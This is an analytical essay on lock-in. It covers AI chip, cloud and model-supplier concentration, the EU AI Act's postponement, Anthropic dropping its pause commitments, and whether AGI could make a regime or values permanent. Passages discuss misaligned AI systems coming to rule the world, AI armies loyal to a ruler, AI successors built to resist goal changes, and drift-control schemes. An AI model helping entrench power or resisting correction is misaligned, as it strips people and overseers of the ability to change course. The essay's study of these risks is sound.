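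### One chip designer or one chip factory

Past purchases can still influence those buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Programmers have been writing software in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system for these chips, since 2007, and they must adapt code that relies on it to run on a rival's chips. More CUDA software attracts more buyers, which gives programmers a reason to learn CUDA, much as offices and typists reinforced QWERTY.

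But a handful of companies buy most AI chips, whereas millions of people typed. The five companies with the $3 trillion in commitments owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies of that size can afford to rewrite software, and Google and Amazon have designed their own chips. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the Google chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second. The big buyers resemble the southern railways of 1886, which were few enough to change their track gauge together.

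Dependence on chip manufacturing is more serious. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*), so a buyer who moves from Nvidia to Google still depends on the same factories. Other inputs also have little spare supply. By value, the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI.

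The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. If the industry leader needed more than four years to add a site, a newcomer would probably need much longer. But Intel led the industry until the late 2010s, so the leader's advantage, while large, has not been permanent.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so a data centre could become outdated well before its lease ends. Its tenant would then have a reason to lobby for cheap electricity and light regulation to keep it profitable, as owners of fossil fuel equipment have done. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, include path dependence among the mechanisms that could amplify AI's environmental harm, and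 want risk assessments before any major expansion. Their study is a literature review with six interviews, so it gives a reason to look for path dependence but does not measure it.

The choice of chips is readily reversible over about four to six years, as owners replace them. Manufacturing is costly to change for at least five years and probably for a decade. Sites and leases are costly to change until their contracts end, which can take up to 30 years. None of these is clearly locked in yet, but manufacturing comes closest, because a war or earthquake in Taiwan could stop production long before anyone had built a replacement.

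### Changing models and changing clouds

Suppose a firm spends £1 million a year on an AI model and a rival offers an equally good one for £800,000. If switching costs £500,000, the firm needs two and a half years to recover the money, by which time both models will be obsolete. If switching costs £50,000, it needs three months. A moderate fall in switching costs can therefore lead customers who never switched to do so often.

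AI is lowering some of these costs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. They rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. This was a favourable case, because the agents ran on Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had bought Bun a few months earlier. Software like Bun is also easy to check, since automated tests can show whether the new version behaves like the old one.

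The hospitals in the invented country would save less. AI agents could convert the patient records and rewrite the programs that read them, but the ministry would still have to choose a new supplier, nurses would have to learn a new system, and parliament would have to amend its law on waiting times. Someone would also have to check that the new service didn't give two patients the same bed. AI makes the software part of a switch much cheaper, so whether anyone switches will increasingly depend on the other parts.

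Early leads among AI model suppliers have not lasted. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year, and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Shares could shift this much with so little switching because use was growing so fast that new customers and projects changed the totals. When growth slows, the loyalty of existing customers will matter more, and leading suppliers may become much harder to displace.

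Customers can often change models without changing cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, for example. Leaving the cloud provider is harder. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Customers had often written software around one provider's tools, and many had to pay to move their data out. The authority found that these barriers were harming competition, although the low switching rate could also partly reflect satisfied customers. Governments can lower some of the barriers because they are legal or commercial. EU law will ban charges for switching cloud providers from January 2027.

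The model companies depend on cloud providers too. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. A customer who switches models may therefore still depend on the same data centres, where a failure could affect both models. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found.

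Open-weight models partly reduce dependence on AI suppliers. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model even if the developer closes. The best trail the leading models by only some months and can do difficult work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A hospital scheduling beds could easily accept a model a few months behind, but a software company whose rivals all use the newest model might not. Either would still need chips to run the model.

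Customers can therefore switch models easily, within weeks for a simple application and perhaps a year for one that regulators have to approve. Changing cloud providers is expensive, and a large organisation should probably allow several years for it. Customers are most at risk of lock-in when they let a supplier's model, cloud and staff training become a single package, because they then have to leave all of it at once.

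### The EU AI Act, amended before it fully applied

Unlike contracts, which have an end date, most laws stay in force until someone changes them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators agreed on it in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. Its rules were to apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026.

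Companies complained about the cost of the high-risk rules, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts. They also agreed to tighten the law by banning AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

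Legislators took more than two and a half years to agree on the Act, but less than six months to agree to postpone a large part of it. Moving a date is simpler than writing a law, but the quick postponement is still evidence against the idea that early rules are automatically hard to change.

The law's structure has lasted better than its timetable. The risk categories, the original bans and the duties for general-purpose models all survived. Pierson's account of institutions suggests that this is because people defend rules they have adapted to. A company that hasn't yet spent anything on compliance gains from a delay. Once it has hired staff and changed its products, it has some reason to want its rivals to bear the same expense. But even rules already in force are not completely safe. The Commission also proposed relaxing companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to make sure their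 staff understood the AI they used.

### Anthropic's commitments to pause

A voluntary commitment is easier to withdraw. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, without needing approval from a parliament or court. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers could set the pace.

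Even if the decision was wrong, the commitments had nothing to reinforce them. A promise to pause becomes harder to keep as rivals catch up, and it does little good unless they make the same promise. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, but a single company cannot impose such restrictions on its competitors.

Publishing a safety framework, a less demanding part of the policy, has become more common. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after Anthropic did, and California has required large AI developers to publish one since January 2026. Developers covered by that law can weaken the commitments in their framework, but they must still have one. As with the AI Act, the basic structure has lasted better than the most demanding requirements.

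These are only two cases, and each is well known partly because something changed, so they can't show how often early rules survive. They suggest that early AI rules are easier to reverse when they are expensive and have not yet applied, and harder to reverse once organisations have built procedures around them. A company can easily reverse its own voluntary commitment at any time. A law like the AI Act is harder to change, but a determined majority can alter large parts of it within a year or two. Good rules can be reversed in these ways as easily as bad ones.

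### Countries that inherit other people's rules

People with no vote on a rule may be unable to change it, even if its makers can amend it in six months. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) raises the concern that African countries will end up with AI rules made elsewhere, which it calls governance dependency. It argues that infrastructure, standards and relationships between regulators are hard to reverse once they exist, and that a small number of governments are shaping them now. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

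Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, as well as national AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries. Nearly all of them heavily emphasized AI as a means of economic development. The risks they discussed were mostly familiar ones like disinformation and data privacy, with little attention to technological dependence or the concentration of power. There were exceptions, notably Morocco, which went further than the others on the risks of advanced AI.

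A country can end up following other countries' AI rules without signing an agreement. A company designs its product to satisfy regulators in its largest markets and sells the same product everywhere. A ministry in a smaller country buys it, trains its staff on it and writes its guidance around the product's categories and safety tests. If the tests miss local problems, the ministry is too small a customer to get them changed. The concentration of computing power makes bargaining even harder. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

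This may not amount to lock-in. Iluobe and Selvan studied governments' public statements, which they acknowledge are not a direct measure of what governments can do. They assert that early arrangements will be hard to reverse but don't test this claim, and the AI Act's first two years suggest that much can still change. Using foreign rules can also be sensible. Many small countries rely on American or European approval of aircraft designs, because repeating the tests would be expensive and a safe aircraft is safe in most places. This argument is weaker for AI, because a model that passes its safety tests in English may do much worse in Hausa. Iluobe and Selvan cite research in which evaluations designed elsewhere did not transfer reliably to African settings.

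Within a few years, a government can amend the national laws it inherited, switch AI models or adapt an open-weight model to its own languages. It has much less power to change an international standard or a product's default settings, and this will probably remain true while it buys most of its AI from abroad. The African Union would have more bargaining power if its members bought AI jointly and insisted on the same tests, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

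## Could advanced AI make values or a regime permanent?

Some researchers expect AGI to allow commitments that last far longer than AI laws, which governments can amend within a few years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

They worry most about value lock-in, in which the values held by all powerful actors become fixed within a narrow range for a very long time. They count it as lock-in if it lasts millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is, even if it eventually ends. The values don't have to be cruel. A world government that kept enforcing one generation's ideas about religion or the treatment of animals would qualify, even if most of that generation had approved.

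### Three definitions and a dictator

Definitions of lock-in differ most over cases where someone could change course but doesn't want to. For example, a dictator who can live indefinitely might rule the whole world through loyal AI systems, with nobody able to remove her. She could abolish the secret police with a single order, but she never will.

Ord describes lock-in as a situation where key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Whether a world ruled by a dictator fits this description depends on whose abilities count, because she could easily change things that her subjects cannot. One could ignore her abilities if she will never use them, but the definition would then be about what people will do rather than what they can do. The problem is harder with AI systems, because it is unclear whether an AI designed to dislike a certain change has the option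 of making it.

Finnveden and colleagues avoid this by defining lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future. The feature must have been notably uncertain before a given moment, and far fewer outcomes must have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has seen how millions of similar civilisations turned out but can't predict effectively random things like the weather. This observer would be almost certain that the secret police will survive, so the dictator's world is locked in. A drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the definition treats a tyrant's whim and the conclusion of a society that has reflected for centuries as the same kind of event.

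William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, prefers a broader idea in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). An event has persistently path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change the expected value of the future. The dictator's takeover meets all three conditions. It would probably still meet them if she had a 30% chance of giving up power one day, since the world's prospects would be much worse than before. It would then be debatable whether uncertainty had fallen far enough for the takeover to count as lock-in.

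According to MacAskill, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, the long-run future could depend on which country it was, even if its system of government later changed many times and no particular policy survived.

The last two definitions give the same answer about the dictator who will never change her mind, and it seems right. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), like Greaves, judge a stable totalitarian regime by expected value rather than by whether revolution remains possible. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of possible routes to lock-in, has a simpler definition that covers any feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries or longer. This definition is easier to apply but would include quite a few ordinary traditions.

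### Why earlier regimes fell

The obvious objection to the idea that anyone could make a regime permanent is that past rulers wanted this and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of past instability.

Foreigners intervene, as when the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire, which was then about a century old. Foreign influence can also be indirect. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Rulers also age and die, and their successors have other ideas. New technologies help new values spread, as the printing press did with Protestantism. People also rebel, often with help from soldiers or officials who were supposed to stop them.

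The reply is that advanced technology could remove each of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AGI systems would not age. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would stop upsetting the existing order. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems wouldn't have to worry about losing their support. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot.

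The evidence about individual causes is mixed. Caplan thought that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Formation Research, which studies lock-in, makes a similar point about North Korea, where each new leader brought a different personality, state of health and level of competence. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, because something else would usually have removed him.

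The causes that remain limit how long a regime can last. Suppose that each of the four causes has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime would last about 25 years on average. If technology removed three of the causes, the average would rise to only about 100 years. For the average to reach a million years, the combined annual risk from all causes, including any that nobody has listed, would have to fall to about one in a million. Finnveden and colleagues say that their list isn't meant to be exhaustive. They are right that past failures don't prove permanence impossible, but showing that it is possible takes more than removing the known causes. They argue that it is possible because an institution could store its values without loss, pursue them without drifting, and prevent anyone from stopping it.

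### Storing values without loss

An institution's founders can leave their words in writing, but they can't answer questions that arise after they die. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. An AGI could spend years learning exactly what the founders meant, and then apply their views to new cases. If whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) becomes possible, the institution could store emulations of its founders.

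It could then protect the stored mind with error correction. Suppose that any copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted during a year. The institution keeps three copies, and at the end of each year it resets all three to whatever the majority says. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

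With seven copies, the yearly risk of an error in any one bit is about one in three million. With 35 copies, the institution could keep a petabyte (about eight quadrillion bits) for a million years with about a 1 in 30,000 chance of any error. Real storage is far more reliable than this example assumes, and engineers have more efficient ways to prevent errors than simple copying.

A similar method protects calculations. The institution runs each step on several machines and passes on the most common result. The hardware needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it roughly doubles when the number of steps goes from a million to a trillion.

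All of this depends on errors being independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world, and even then one event might conceivably affect them all. Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument solid. Their claim about preserving information is hard to dispute, but a perfectly preserved constitution has no effect unless someone continues to obey it.

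### Pursuing values without drift

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that AI systems would faithfully pursue the stored values. Developers would first have to align the AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this problem has no widely agreed solution.

The reply is that lock-in requires only an easier version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a system much smarter than people. A dominant institution could ban rival AI, so it could use its own even if checking it were slow and expensive. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might prefer a system that mostly agreed with them to an endless series of human successors.

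An institution that already dominates the world could plausibly use advanced AI to make its values or rule permanent, but it first has to reach that position. While it is still competing with rivals, it would risk falling behind if it used AI that is slow and expensive to check, so it may come to power with systems it doesn't fully understand. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. They don't discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions.

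An aligned AI might also change as it learns. Error correction prevents accidental changes to stored data, but not changes that result from correctly processing new information. Suppose an AI's goal is to guarantee every citizen one vote. A century later, people can make digital copies of themselves, and one man makes a thousand. The founders never considered whether each copy should vote, and either answer changes what the goal means in practice. After enough such decisions, the institution may be pursuing a goal its founders would not recognise.

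Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this kind of drift. The institution could restart the original AI, explain the new situation and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The institution could also restart many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. It could reset AI systems with routine jobs to a tested state every day, and have those that must learn more work under supervisors that have learned less.

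If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe but mediocre option and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological progress, so that new questions rarely arose. But an institution that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

Restarting the original AI doesn't completely remove the problem. To judge a dispute about digital citizens, it has to learn a century of history, and someone has to choose which history it learns. Voting among copies removes random differences but not mistakes that all the copies make, and today's models often make the same mistakes.

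AI systems may also build their own replacements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI would never help it to trample on other countries. The guarantee would last only if each system refused to help build a successor without the same restriction. Developers already find AI behaviour difficult to steer, and making a behaviour persist across many generations of systems would presumably be harder. If the restriction had a 99.9% chance of surviving each handover, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. The method would also suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers think they will need in order to correct dangerous mistakes.

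The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in follows from AI being immortal. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't die either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He also doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind where learning could not affect them.

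Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough to make values permanent. But firms and nations change partly because they consist of people who have their own aims and eventually leave, and nobody can restore a firm to its state in 1950. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI's values may be mixed up with its other knowledge, and they propose the resets and supervisors for that case. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Nobody has tried these methods for long enough to know whether they work. They seem more plausible for an institution that is willing to stagnate than for one that wants to keep learning.

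If institutions that thought hard enough about ethics all reached similar conclusions, a thoughtful institution couldn't preserve just any values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to ask certain questions.

### Staying in power

Finnveden and colleagues also call the rest of the argument solid. It assumes an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance. Loyal AI systems do all its essential work, so it can survive strikes and desertions. It can also watch everyone, in the extreme case by assigning a human-level AI to each person around the clock.

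Computing would have to become much cheaper before an institution could afford that surveillance. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, eight leading AI chips rented for about $10 an hour in total and probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running them for a year would cost $87,600, and doing so for every person alive would cost about $700 trillion, or roughly six times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 6% of output, a smaller share than many countries spend on health. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

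It is much less clear that any institution would achieve such dominance. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier argued that lock-in could make this the most important century, took up the question in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). He thinks technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what is going on, but is least likely to remove competition between societies. That competition might still end if whoever first automated research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky calls himself "far from confident" in this reasoning.

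Hanson is more sceptical, arguing that immortal beings can compete with one another indefinitely. The only scenario in MacAskill's book that he finds remotely capable of producing a takeover is one in which a single AI very rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he thinks that is unlikely. Even a large lead might not be enough. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a much weaker country could overtake the leading economy by building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, because no economy on Earth could match the swarm's energy output. A dominant power would therefore have to control both the ground and access to space.

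Hanson adds that any ruler of the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so lock-in here does not mean "forever". Finnveden and colleagues make the same exception. This is a good reason not to call such a regime strictly permanent, but the competition would come too late to help anyone who lived under the regime before then.

Continued competition could also lead to a predictable future that nobody chose. Karnofsky describes a galaxy that fills with the most productive and aggressive beings because they defeat or outgrow everyone else. The values of powerful actors would then stay within a narrow range. He contrasts this with deliberate lock-in and with a world that remains unpredictable, perhaps because people take steps to keep it so.

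Rivals could also lock in an agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design their automated armies to obey a treaty, with no single ruler over both. Each country would need to be able to inspect the other's AI well enough to know that it would obey.

### Feasible, but how likely?

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if aliens don't interfere, and they put the overall chance that this is feasible at 20% or more. These estimates are judgements about whether such stability is possible, not about how likely it is to happen.

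Finnveden and colleagues point out that many groups would want to make something permanent. A dictator might want to preserve his rule, libertarians might want permanent limits on government, and almost everyone might want to ban weapons that could end civilisation. A society that AGI had made enormously rich could afford to do this. Getting others to agree would probably be harder than paying for it. Perhaps, too, almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't change if they changed their minds.

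Even a society that opposes lock-in could become more likely to end up locked in as time passes. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a stable state that it can't leave, its chance of doing so within a thousand years is 63%. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep resisting it, whereas a few years under a government that favours it might be enough to bring it about. But a society that kept getting better at preventing takeovers could reduce the yearly chance quickly enough to avoid one indefinitely.

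Hanson warns that the prevention might itself be dangerous, because a central power strong enough to restrain everyone else could impose its own values. Finnveden and colleagues, who think some stability may be needed, suggest designing an institution so that it can change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection.

### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill argues that this century's events are fairly likely to have lasting effects, and that these effects could come about in several ways besides AGI-run institutions.

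He asks us to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his own mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The regime might then have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders interfered. Biological immortality could have a similar effect by keeping the same people in power. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human might come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness, so a regime run by copies of Stalin may not have been very stable.

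People could also design their successors. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would then need no surveillance, because its citizens would be designed to approve of it. Even a free society could entrench its opinions this way. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works similarly, designing children to agree with their parents could stop it.

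Individuals might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could modify his mind so that no evidence would ever make him doubt. He might do it to prove his loyalty, or because everyone around him had done so. If he also made himself want to keep the belief, he would never have a reason to undo the change. This becomes a long-term problem for everyone else if such people hold power for a very long time.

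Finally, defence-dominance, meaning that territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, might become lasting. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks that the distances between stars could make the advantage permanent. Whoever first claimed a star system could then keep it, and the rules for allocating space, perhaps first come, first served, would determine who held power for the rest of history. Nobody knows whether star systems would be so easy to defend.

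MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of the fall will come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance falls to about 1,660, roughly a third less. A fall of this size would leave the outcome far from certain, but would still be a very large effect for one century.

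MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He bases it on the high probability of AGI this century, his expectation that one country or alliance will become far more powerful than the rest, and the long history of rulers trying to entrench themselves. That history is well documented, but his expectation about power depends on the same disputed question of whether AI progress will let one side pull far ahead.

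### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler might secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only 10 years at first. They use those years to secure another 20, those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If it is possible, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for indefinite rule.

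The periods add up quickly. After n terms, the leaders have ruled for

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years,

which is more than 10 million years after 20 terms. But they have to succeed every time. If each term has a 95% chance of running its full length and securing the next, the chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Even this result favors the rulers more than it appears to, because it assumes that each term lasts twice as long as the one before but carries the same 5% risk. Over the first 10 years, that risk is about 0.5% a year. The twentieth term lasts more than 5 million years, so the yearly risk is about one in 100 million, or about half a million times lower. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5%, the rulers would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

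If the risk stays at 5% per term, the regime is also certain to fall eventually. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, the rulers must reduce the risk from term to term so quickly that all the risks, added together, come to a finite total. If the risk halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, the chance of never failing is about 90%. If it falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its original level, the total grows without limit and the regime eventually fails. (With risks that small, "eventually" could be later than the last star.)

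MacAskill gives reasons why the risk might fall, such as better surveillance, better AI advisers and fewer surprises from new technology, but he doesn't show that it would fall this fast. Politicians already use one term in office to make the next more likely, and no ruler's hold on power has kept doubling for long. But past rulers all had to contend with ageing, rivals and supporters who could desert them.

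The argument also assumes that the rulers go on wanting the same thing, as a reader suggested in a comment on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, where MacAskill restates the idea. Each extension gives them more time to grow bored, quarrel or change their minds. Escape velocity therefore can't lock in values without some way of preventing drift. MacAskill's own benign version relies on motivations changing, since a one-month pause in AI development gives people time to see that they need a longer one.

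### Lock-in with nobody in charge

Values and beliefs might also become fixed without a dictator or a plan. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) analyses groups in which people learn from an AI while the AI learns from them. People may repeat the AI's claims back to it, and the AI may treat their agreement as new evidence. Confidence in those claims would then grow without any new information.

Whether this happens depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how much weight each member gives to the others' stated beliefs. It is the same kind of threshold as the propagation ratio for errors that spread among AI agents. Below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, at least one member never does, and in some networks nobody does. For one AI and 100 people, the eigenvalue is

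√(100 × λ₁ × λ₂),

where λ₁ is the weight each person gives to the AI's belief and λ₂ is the weight the AI gives to each person's. It exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1, so the group can become stuck on a false belief even though its members heavily discount what they hear. The theorem is about idealised learners, however. The paper accepts that other forces pull people away from lock-in, and leaves open how those forces interact with the feedback.

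*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar loop for values. Institutions influence people, people influence the AI they use, and the AI influences institutions. If one changes more slowly, the others slow down too. In the paper's model, the effect is worse in networks where a few people have very many connections, because values that become fixed among those people spread disproportionately to everyone else.

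No one guards either loop, so both are much easier to escape than the dictator's world. Developers could stop counting an AI's own opinions as evidence when users repeat them, and people could consult sources the AI hadn't influenced. But they would first have to notice that their agreement came from the loop, which is difficult when everyone they ask agrees.

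## How crises and lock-in affect each other

A feedback loop between people and their AI would lock in beliefs slowly, but a crisis can lock in an arrangement within days, because people accept in an emergency what they would normally resist. Crises also bring down arrangements that looked permanent, and an entrenched technology can make the next crisis worse.

### Emergency measures that outlive the emergency

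The best-known account of how crises entrench power is the ratchet hypothesis, which the economist Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. According to the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, national crises eroded the traditional barriers to the government's growth and left legacies that long outlasted each crisis. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) explains that governments respond to an emergency by passing laws, creating agencies and enlarging budgets, and that many of these changes turn out to be permanent. The agencies acquire staff and clients who would lose out if the agencies closed.

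The Second World War shows that some changes made during a crisis persist much more than others. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. But in 1943 the government also began requiring employers to deduct income tax from wages, and that requirement remains in force.

*Crises and government* (2018) tests the ratchet hypothesis on currency crises. Government was larger five years after a crisis, and the increase was greater after ten. This fits a ratchet, because a temporary response should have faded by then. However, something else could have caused both the crisis and the growth.

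The economist Bryan Caplan believed Higgs's story for over a decade, until he read a critique by Tyler Cowen, which he quotes in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*. Cowen points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western governments were already growing well before 1914. These examples show that government can grow without a crisis, but crises could still speed up that growth.

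Crises can also shrink the state. In People's Pundit Daily (2018), a commentator who usually sides with Higgs concedes that International Monetary Fund research on labour and product market reforms may support the opposite hypothesis, that economic crises force politicians to cut back. Whether the state grows or shrinks seems to depend partly on who is in office. Between 1975 and 2015, slumps in growth led to larger increases in spending and regulation under left-wing governments.

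### Do states of emergency damage democracy?

Emergency powers are a more direct route to a permanent regime than a bigger budget, because they let a leader bypass the courts and parliament. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The two political scientists had described their method a year earlier, in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown. They also allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

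The 75% increase is relative, so its importance depends on the underlying risk. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so 54 declines would imply a risk of roughly 2% a year. Raising that by 75% gives 3.5%, which is a serious increase, but more than 96% of the years spent under an emergency would still pass without a decline beginning.

It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline or the reverse. The first edition of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59% and compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency. An insurgency could also cause both the emergency and the decline.

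The Covid-19 pandemic provides a partial test of whether emergencies cause democratic decline, because no government chose its timing. During the first wave, 99 governments declared states of emergency. Four months into the pandemic, the V-Dem Institute's *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) reported that most democracies had committed no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones. It found concerning developments in 89 countries, but most of those were already autocracies. Four months is a short time, but the pattern suggests that emergencies mainly speed up a decline that has other causes.

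The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* draws a similar conclusion from five countries that had each been stable democracies for at least 15 years. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's government was already weakening the courts and the press before the failed coup of 2016. During the two-year emergency that followed, it purged the civil service and universities, closed media outlets and changed the constitution to give the president sweeping powers. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution remained. Hungary's government used migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine to justify separate emergencies, sometimes with several in force at once. The institute chose countries where democracy had declined, so its study shows how emergencies can damage democracy but not how often they do.

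Other emergency measures have not lasted. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them for almost seven years after the war. The government abolished them in 1952, after a motorist refused to show his card to a policeman and the judges who heard his case criticised the practice of demanding them. In India, Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution during the emergency of the 1970s to limit judicial review of emergency declarations. She then called an election and lost, and her successors reversed the amendment.

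South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building. Crowds gathered, staff helped legislators meet and vote, and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt was over by morning. In all three countries, people outside the government could still refuse to cooperate, and in Seoul that included the soldiers, whereas an army of loyal AI systems would have followed the order without hesitating.

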